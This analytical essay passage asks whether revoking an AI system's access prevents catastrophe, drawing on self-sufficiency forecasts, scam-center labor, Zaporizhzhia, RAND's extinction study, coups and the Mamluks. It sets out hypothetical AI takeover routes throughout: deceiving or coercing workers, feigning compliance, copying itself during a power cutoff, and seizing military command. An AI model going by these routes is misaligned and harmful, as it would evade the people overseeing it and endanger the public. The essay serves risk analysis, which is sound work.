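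Chips would last much longer than the power. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on up to 16,384 chips. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes. But training is unusually fragile because the chips work in step, so one fault can stop the whole job. If the chips are running separate copies of a finished model, a fault stops only the copies that use the faulty machine.

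Many faults don't need a new part. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand GPUs, the type of chip that most AI models run on. Of 58 incidents, 8 needed new hardware and 50 needed only a fix such as a restart, which an AI system could do by itself. Hardware failed at a much higher rate at IBM. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that 2 to 5% of IBM's hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed a repair by the vendor.

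If a fraction *f* of the machines breaks each month and nobody repairs any, half still work after ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *f*) months. That is a little over a year at 5% a month, and about 11 years at the second-hand cluster's rate of 8 failures per 128 chips a year. An AI system could also keep spare machines. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that large clusters need 5 to 20% extra capacity to absorb GPU failures, even with people doing repairs.

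Wear over many years is harder to estimate. Shilov reports an unnamed Google architect's claim that datacenter GPUs last only one to three years (*Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*). Goedecke collects evidence of longer lives, including Google's statement that its eight-year-old AI chips are still fully utilized. Goedecke's named examples are more convincing than the anonymous claim, but people were maintaining those chips.

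AI already does part of the repair work. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that diagnoses faulty machines and has cut downtime by 18.3% for GPUs. Somebody still has to replace the faulty part, but a data center needs few people on site. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) puts the full-time staff of a typical 250,000-square-foot building at about 50, half of them contractors. Far more people work elsewhere to supply what the building needs.

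### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure behind them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to operate robots that maintained power plants, mined quartz, turned it into silicon wafers, etched the wafers into chips and constructed buildings to house the chips. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that such systems might exist within five years and were more likely than not to exist within ten.

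The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. A system might be able to run a power plant through robots but still stop running if humanity died out, because nobody had installed the robots. Cotra doesn't expect this gap to last more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chipmakers would rush to automate.

An AI system that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself. This dependence provides some protection against extinction, but much less against a takeover. Cotra points out that AI systems might keep firm control of the world while people still did essential physical work for them.

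A later post on Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter Cotra edits, describes how far AI is from self-sufficiency in each part of the economy. It calls AI "adequate" in a sector once removing all the people would cut output by less than 100%. No major sector has reached that point. Farms have had machinery for centuries, but the tractors would sit still if nobody worked there. The post also warns that people may not notice when AI research becomes adequate, because nobody would hand the work to AI systems that could barely do it. The same could be true of a power plant or a chip factory, so people might keep counting on AI's dependence on them after it had ended.

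### Cotra and Lee on robots, know-how and scale

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated the forecast in June 2026, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10% and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. His median estimate is 50 years.

Cotra and Lee disagree most about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra thinks these aren't very useful mainly because their "brains" aren't good enough, which AI progress could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. He says human hands have far better touch and control than robot hands, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot might need a new elbow motor every week. He adds that even Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, seemed ready to spread everywhere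 six years earlier and still haven't.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots. Cotra asks whether one could extrapolate once production was doubling every year. Suppose factories make 10,000 useful robots in the first year and double their output annually. They will have made a million in about 7 years, 100 million in 13 and a billion in under 17. Needing ten times as many robots therefore adds only about three years. Most of the gap between Cotra's 10 years and Lee's 50 must come from disagreement about when the doubling starts and whether the robots last. If each robot wore out after a week, keeping a million at work would take 52 million replacements or repairs a year.

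Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on knowing which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out what was missing by trial and error. The profit argument is plausible for chip factories, where demand far exceeds supply, but weaker for the thousands of less profitable suppliers behind them. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any job.

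The delivery robots Lee cites are only modest evidence about chip factories, since Starship had thin profit margins and little reason to hurry. His better point is that automation usually leaves the last few percent of a job to people. A company buys a machine that does 95 or 99% of the work and pays someone to carry parts to it or fix it. That has been the pattern for two centuries, and self-sufficient AI would need to break it in every essential industry. Cotra also mentions a route that doesn't require factories full of robots, in which superintelligent systems design microscopic machines that copy themselves. She and Lee disagree about how soon that could happen, and neither has much evidence.

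### An AI population with human hands

AI systems wouldn't have to wait for good robots if people did the physical work for them. Cotra and Lee discuss a milestone weaker than full self-sufficiency, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more earlier, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

Cotra suggests that a thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee first says tens of millions, then says he isn't sure whether the number is millions or hundreds of millions. His reason is that the work is spread across many places. If the system needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Someone also has to be on site to climb a pole and replace a fiber-optic cable.

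Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI population running, and Lee doesn't object. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track this number as it falls, because once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people could keep a hostile AI system running.

### Labor without informed consent

Even an AI system's dependence on tens of millions of people might give little protection, because they may do the work it needs without agreeing to help it. An engineer who keeps the grid running for hospitals and homes also keeps it running for data centers, so nobody has to lie to the engineer or ask for a favor. The Belfer Center cites a projection that data centers will use between 6.7 and 12% of US electricity by 2028. Even at 12%, an engineer who refused to work would mostly cut off other people.

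Workers who deal directly with the AI system, such as the technicians in its data center, have a clearer choice. The system could pay them, deceive them or force them, as human employers and states have done.

Suppliers who know they are helping criminals sometimes keep doing so for the money. For years, Thailand supplied electricity and internet service to towns in Myanmar that host online scam centers. Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025) reports that the electricity alone brought in about $1.4 million a month. Thailand had interrupted the supply before, but it took its most decisive action only in February 2025, after a Chinese actor's rescue from one of the centers caused alarm abroad and tour groups began to stay away.

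Pay would probably be less effective at getting people to work for an AI system if they believed it was going to kill them, since they wouldn't expect to live to spend the money. But the system might need only 50 people per data center, and some of them might not believe the warnings.

Deception can recruit many people. UN Geneva (2026) reports credible estimates that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia, and that by March 2025 traffickers had brought in victims from 66 countries. Many came for jobs that didn't exist, and once they arrived and learned the truth, their captors had to use force. An AI system might be able to deceive people for much longer, because an order to replace a faulty chip looks the same whoever benefits. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned system appears to comply while a shrinking group of people nominally manages it.

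If the technicians found out, they could walk out that day. The data center would lose machines slowly, though, and the system might have months to find replacements. A walkout at the power plants would stop the system within days, but those workers have the most reason to stay because everyone else needs the power too.

### How far force can go

The scam centers also show that force can keep large numbers of people at work. The workers do fairly simple tasks in guarded compounds, where managers can easily check the results. Skilled work is different, to judge by the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces seized in March 2022.

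The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had nearly 11,000 employees before the occupation, 159 of them licensed to operate its reactors. Training a licensed operator takes about ten years. Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators* reports that more than half of the employees left. Another 2,500 refused to sign contracts with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, although the occupiers tortured and imprisoned people who refused. The exiled mayor of the plant's town says in *Only a minority of Zaporizhzhia NPP employees went to work* that just over 2,000 people signed, some under duress, and that Rosatom sent specialists from its other plants.

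All six reactors are still shut down, partly because of the refusals and partly because the plant lost the reservoir that supplied its cooling water. Russia also made its own staff shortage worse by banning everyone who still worked for the plant's Ukrainian owner (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Bars Ukrainian Operators From Zaporizhzhia*). The plant's managers told the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, that they had about 5,000 staff and enough operators for a shutdown. The agency's head agrees, but a Ukrainian industry group calls the shortage catastrophic (Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian industry group challenges Grossi's assessment of staffing crisis*).

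So a state with its own army and nuclear industry has kept the plant shut down, perhaps not very safely, but has not managed to run it. An AI system that seized a chip factory would have no equivalent of Rosatom to send replacement staff. A technician working under threat could also damage the machines in ways that are hard to spot.

The earpieces in Cotra and Lee's discussion could change this. If the AI system tells workers what to do, they need little training and are easy to replace, and the system can watch for sabotage through the cameras they wear. Forced labor in a chip factory might then be more like forced labor in a scam center. An estimated 300,000 people are in those centers, far more than Cotra's thousand but far fewer than Lee's tens of millions.

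An AI system without armed robots would still need human allies to use force for it, and they could turn on it. In Myanmar, for example, an armed militia protects scam compounds. Survivors quoted in the UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026) say that border officials helped recruiters and that police extorted money.

### When a government cuts the supply

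Governments that discover an operation can cut off its outside supplies. On 5 February 2025, Thailand cut electricity to five places on the Myanmar border, along with internet and fuel supplies. That evening the lights were still on in Shwe Kokko, one of the main scam towns. A militia officer told Radio Free Asia that Thailand had been cutting the power on and off for months, so people already had generators and solar panels. The compounds had also begun using Starlink satellite internet, according to Myanmar Now's *Thailand to shut off electricity to Myanmar's scam hubs*.

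The cutoff reduced electricity use in Shwe Kokko by 40%, according to The Nation's *Will Thailand successfully end call-centre gangs after utility cuts?* (2025). But Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar’s cyber-scam industry limps on amid regional crackdown* describes an earlier cutoff that the industry survived in much the same way.

This would be harder for a large data center. Thailand had been supplying about 20 megawatts to all five places together, whereas one Amazon data center in Virginia has 93 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, or about 230 megawatts in total. Diesel generators typically burn a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so running them all would take about 1.4 million liters a day, more than 40 tanker trucks' worth. A government would almost certainly notice the deliveries and could stop them. Small groups of machines scattered around ordinary buildings would be much harder to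 cut off from power.

Cutting off supplies also hurts people unconnected to the target. The Nation's *Myawaddy in chaos after Thailand cuts power to Myanmar scam towns* (2025) reports that hospitals and businesses in the area suffered badly and that more than 20 filling stations ran out of fuel, though most residents had no link to the scams. A nationwide blackout would be far worse. When Southern California lost power in 2011, San Diego's sewage pumps backed up in less than 12 hours. National Geographic quotes a grid researcher who considers the loss of drinking water the most immediate threat to life. Shutting down the internet would also disrupt the people trying to find the copies.

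Sharing infrastructure gives both sides a reason to protect it. Even a shut-down nuclear plant needs outside electricity for cooling. *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine observed a local ceasefire in September 2026 so that workers could repair the plant's external power supply. An AI system that wasn't self-sufficient would have a similar reason to avoid damaging the grid. But a long blackout would do more lasting harm to people than to the system, because a model can restart from its stored weights when the power returns.

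Disconnecting a single data center from the power grid avoids most of the harm to bystanders, but the authorities have to know which one to disconnect, and its generators could give the system up to four days to copy itself elsewhere.

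## Whether catastrophe needs lasting possession or only brief access

The fifth premise of the argument from revocability is that a catastrophe takes longer than withdrawal, so the access window *W* closes before the time *T* that the harm requires. This can be true of some harms and not others because *T* varies so much. An AI system with four days of generator power could not build a robot army if that took ten years, but if it only had to send one command, it could finish with nearly all of the four days left.

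An AI system might do something that nobody can undo. It might seize control of something for a few hours and use that control to stop anyone from taking it back. Or it might build up money, machines and influence over many years, until people could no longer resist it.

### Acts that nobody can undo

Suppose an agent with access to a hospital's patient records posts them all online. The hospital may cancel the agent's credential within the hour, but the records stay public. For an act like this, *T* ends when withdrawing access would no longer make a difference, which can be long before the damage is complete. Patients may suffer from the leak for years, though the agent needed access for only a few minutes.

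Stix and colleagues rate incidents partly by their persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Revoking access interrupts a harm only while the harm still depends on that access.

Preparation gives people extra time only if they can recognize it as misuse. An agent that spends three weeks learning how the hospital's systems work together may be doing what its operator asked. *W* starts with the first misuse, so those three weeks give the operator no extra time.

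An organization can respond by making dangerous acts slower or reversible. If the hospital's software holds every bulk export for 24 hours and alerts two members of staff, *T* rises from minutes to a day. If the hospital keeps backups of deleted files for 30 days, staff can undo any deletion within that time. Both measures allow more time to revoke access before the harm becomes permanent, though they don't make revocation itself faster. They also slow down legitimate work and cover only the acts that somebody anticipated.

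### RAND's study of extinction

It is much harder to say whether brief access could be enough to end humanity. Michael Vermeer, who wrote the RAND paper on last resorts, also led the three-person RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try, and counted only the death of every human as extinction.

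The team examined three scenarios. In the first, AI causes a nuclear war. The team found no plausible way for this to kill everyone, even if somebody launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, because people are too numerous and too scattered. In the second, AI causes a pandemic. The team couldn't rule out extinction in this scenario, although a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Engineered diseases might be deadlier, but an AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

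The third scenario is deliberate heating of the planet. The team thinks ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, but that mass-producing far more potent greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team called this "a true extinction threat" but admitted that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

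The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

A system that lacked any one of them would fail. Vermeer adds that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident and each would be immensely difficult, but that it isn't absurd to think AI could kill everyone. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because of such an uncertain danger. The recommendations are instead to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research.

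The last of the four requirements supports the fifth premise. Once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on would "almost certainly shut down", according to the study, and the system would still have to find the survivors. *T* for extinction is therefore longer than the power grid would last, so only a self-sufficient AI could finish killing everyone. *Extinction of the human species* gives similarly demanding conditions. A catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone in every environment that people inhabit, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and defeat people's efforts to understand and respond to it.

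### Taking control first

A reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objects that people who take power by force seldom do so by killing everyone. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI system that had gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. A comment under the article adds that the system would not need to hurry, since it might have billions of years.

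If this is right, a system doesn't need to be able to survive without people before it takes over. It could make the people it ruled build the robots that would replace them. RAND's fourth requirement would still apply, but the system could meet it after taking over.

Rotterdam is weak evidence that taking control is quick, though. The German army had already invaded and could credibly threaten to destroy more cities, so an AI system would need a similarly serious threat and a way to sustain it. The reply is more convincing about what could happen after a takeover than about how easily one could happen. It also objects that RAND considered only three methods, when a superintelligence might think of others. That is possible, but the objection gives no way to estimate *T*, and the Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative.

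### Catastrophes that leave survivors

RAND's team required the system to keep operating after its victims had died because it would have to hunt down the last survivors. Most people would call the deaths of several billion people a catastrophe even if others survived. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who estimate "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, define doom differently. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization.

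Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios from the literature on loss of control and found that researchers most often describe great damage that people could still contain, perhaps at enormous cost. Stix and colleagues call this "bounded" loss of control and put extinction in a separate category, "strict" loss of control.

A nuclear war that used every warhead on Earth wouldn't meet RAND's standard of extinction, though Vermeer calls it cataclysmic. An AI system that started such a war would need no further resources or access once the missiles were launched. Cutting its power an hour later wouldn't save any cities. So the fifth premise may well hold for extinction but not for the deaths of billions.

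Dependence on people restrains a system only if the system cares about surviving. If its goal ended with the act itself, or if it gave its own future no weight, the prospect of losing the power grid a day later wouldn't deter it. Dependence also wouldn't prevent a catastrophe caused by mistake, because the system wouldn't have considered whether it would survive the result. RAND's finding that extinction couldn't happen by accident doesn't extend to smaller catastrophes. A warning system that wrongly reported an incoming attack, for example, might start a war within minutes.

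Even extinction might not require an AI system to survive until the last people die. According to passages quoted by The Sociable, survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, which could kill them long after the system was gone. This weakens the case that a system must be able to keep running without human maintainers to cause extinction.

### Coups and borrowed command

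Army officers don't own the tanks, the barracks or the soldiers' loyalty, and a government can dismiss any officer by order. Yet there were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Sometimes a few battalions were enough, because they could keep other forces from intervening.

The plotters in a coup use the command they have been given against the people who could take it away. Once they have arrested the ministers and the rest of the army is staying in its barracks, nobody will carry out an order to dismiss the plotters. In the argument from revocability, *W* then no longer has an end. The plotters need their soldiers to obey them only until then, which may be a few hours.

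They also need other officers to stay out of it. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by making success look inevitable. Suppose an officer who fights for the government gains 1 if the coup fails and loses 4 if it succeeds, while an officer who does nothing gains and loses nothing. If *q* is the chance that the coup fails, fighting is worthwhile only when

*q* − 4(1 − *q*) > 0,

which means that *q* has to be above 80%. The plotters don't have to convince this officer that they will win. They only have to look as if they have more than a one-in-five chance.

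Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make coups easier:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, which each generation of AI systems would pass on to the next one it helped to design.
- A few people could have sole use of AI that surpasses human experts at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

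All three assume AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two also assume that governments or armies have deployed it widely. Given such AI, Forethought sees four routes to a military coup. In three of them, the plotters turn the army's own machines against the government, through a badly designed chain of command, a secret loyalty or hacking. In the fourth, they secretly build a new force, the robot army that Lee thought people would notice and stop. Forethought agrees that people would notice it today, but expects AI to design and make the weapons without workers who could report it. The three routes that use existing weapons don't need a factory, so they could be over in hours.

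These plotters are people, but an AI system might gain power through them. Forethought warns that a coup leader could unknowingly rely on misaligned systems, which might help the coup succeed and then seize power themselves. It recommends that no one person be able to command enough military AI for a coup, that armies use AI from several independent developers, and that autonomous weapons have a remote off switch that works regardless of what the AI model inside them does.

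### How the Mamluks took Egypt

Slave soldiers called Mamluks carried out a coup of this kind in 1250. The Arabic word *mamluk* means "owned", according to *The Mamlūks in Egypt and Syria*. Muslim rulers bought Mamluks from Central Asia and the Eurasian steppes and usually freed them after military training, but a Mamluk still owed his position and income to the ruler he served.

Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt relied unusually heavily on his Mamluks. According to Levanoni, in *Shajar al-Durr*, most of his army had once deserted him on campaign, and afterwards he trusted only his own Mamluks. He bought them in great numbers and gave them high military posts. He also abandoned the custom of mixing ethnic groups in the army, which rulers of the time normally followed to keep a political balance. Forethought's advice to get military AI from several developers serves much the same purpose as that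 custom.

Al-Salih died in November 1249, during a crusade led by the king of France. His son Turanshah arrived in February and started giving positions to his own followers. Levanoni describes him drunkenly cutting the tips off candles, naming a Mamluk commander with each cut and promising to do the same to him. In early May, about ten weeks after he arrived, the Mamluks murdered him. He had revealed that he meant to revoke their positions before he was able to do it.

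A Roman slave's fund was a poor basis for a revolt because the master could take it back. The Mamluks' positions were also revocable, but they gave the Mamluks command of the soldiers Turanshah would have needed to remove them.

The Mamluks took much longer to secure Egypt than to kill the sultan. They put al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, on the throne. The caliph in Baghdad, in theory the source of every Muslim ruler's authority, objected to a woman ruling and offered to send a man. In July, news came that relatives of the old sultan had retaken Damascus. The Mamluks replaced Shajar al-Durr with Aybak, a commander she had married, and when more provinces joined the opposition, they temporarily replaced him with a child from the old dynasty. The struggle ended only when they won a battle in 1253. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

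### Whether other people have to accept the result

The Mamluks did all this because they needed other people to accept them. Hume, in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, argues that every government depends on such acceptance. The governed are always stronger than their rulers, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might have driven his ordinary subjects like animals, but he must have led his Mamluks "like men, by their opinion".

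The main weakness in comparing a coup with an AI system's brief command is that soldiers may accept a general as their new ruler, particularly if they disliked the old one, but few would knowingly accept an AI system that had forged their orders. An AI system that gained a few hours of obedience by deception would probably lose it as soon as the soldiers found out, though they might do irreversible damage first. It could keep their obedience longer by staying behind a human figurehead, as the Mamluks did with a child sultan.

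But Hume assumes the ruler is a single person, whose "bodily force can reach but a small way". Someone with an army of obedient machines doesn't have that limit, and neither does an AI system that controls the machines itself. Forethought argues that people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and warns that military automation could remove it. Strikes and civil disobedience might also stop working if machines could replace the strikers.

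People's consent therefore protects them more when more of the work still depends on them. Armies still consist mainly of human soldiers, and AI systems still rely on human workers for power and repairs. An AI system that seized command today would face most of the Mamluks' difficulties without their advantage of being human. Each job that an army or a power company automates reduces those difficulties slightly.

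### Slow accumulation

The fifth premise is most convincing when a system has to earn money, recruit allies and build factories before it can do great harm. That would probably take years, and even the Pentagon's seven-month removal of Claude was quick by comparison. Suppose a system needs ten years, and people have a 30% chance each year of discovering what it is doing and stopping it. Its chance of lasting that long is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the yearly chance of stopping it is only 10%, its chance of lasting rises to about 35%, so a long *T* protects people much less when they aren't looking carefully.

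There may also be no misuse to discover. If people willingly hand over one responsibility after another, the access window never starts. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen this way. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't make disempowerment permanent, because people may keep the right to decide, have replacements available, and maintain institutions that can change the arrangement. As long as they do, they can reverse the disempowerment even years later.

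### The state of vulnerability

A system can also finish accumulating access before it does anything wrong. Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an advanced AI system already has enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself, and only a trigger is missing. They compare it to a bomb with its wires and explosives in place that nobody has set off.

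People can create this situation, for example by putting an AI system in charge of critical work because their competitors have. A system can also create it by exploiting security holes to get resources nobody meant it to have.

The trigger is a malfunction, which Stix and colleagues define broadly enough to include misalignment. They use "pure malfunction" for cases in which a system's goals are fine but it fails in some unforeseen way. In their example, users asked an early GPT model about one very rare string of characters, and it explained the word "distribute" instead. This was harmless in a text generator, but an equally strange failure could be disastrous in a system that controls weapons.

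Suppose an army spends five years handing over its supplies, communications and drones to one AI system. The system does its job well and misuses nothing, so *W* hasn't started. If something then goes wrong, the system already has everything that a rebel gathering resources slowly would have needed years to get. *T* might be a few hours, counted from the first misuse.

The threat of losing access wouldn't prevent a pure malfunction either, because it can deter only a system that compares the rewards of good behavior with the risks of rebellion.

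Stix and colleagues accept that society might remain "suspended" in this state for a long time, but doubt that it could stay there forever without a loss of control. They conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless the chance of a trigger is zero. Even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never malfunction.

A risk that never reaches zero doesn't make catastrophe inevitable, because the yearly chances can add up to a small total. If the chance of disaster is 1% every year, the total reaches 63% over a century. But if it starts at 1% and safeguards halve it each year, the total never exceeds 2%. The risk would have to keep falling quickly, though, and Stix and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that it would: every change in a system's abilities, permissions or surroundings changes the risk, so safeguards that worked last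 year may not work this year. Their first recommendation is to keep advanced AI out of the most dangerous positions. Failing that, they recommend thorough testing, constant monitoring and emergency plans that people can carry out easily.

The following times are rough estimates, counted from the first misuse:

| Kind of harm | How long the system needs its access | Could revocation come first? |
|---|---|---|
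| An act that nobody can undo | Seconds to hours | Seldom, unless the act has a built-in delay or someone recognizes the preparations |
| A seizure of command that becomes lasting control | Hours or days to seize it, though opponents may resist for years | Only at the start, while the people or machines that would carry out the order still obey it |
| Slow accumulation of money, machines and influence | Years | Yes, if people notice and act before the system is able to seize command or do irreversible damage |
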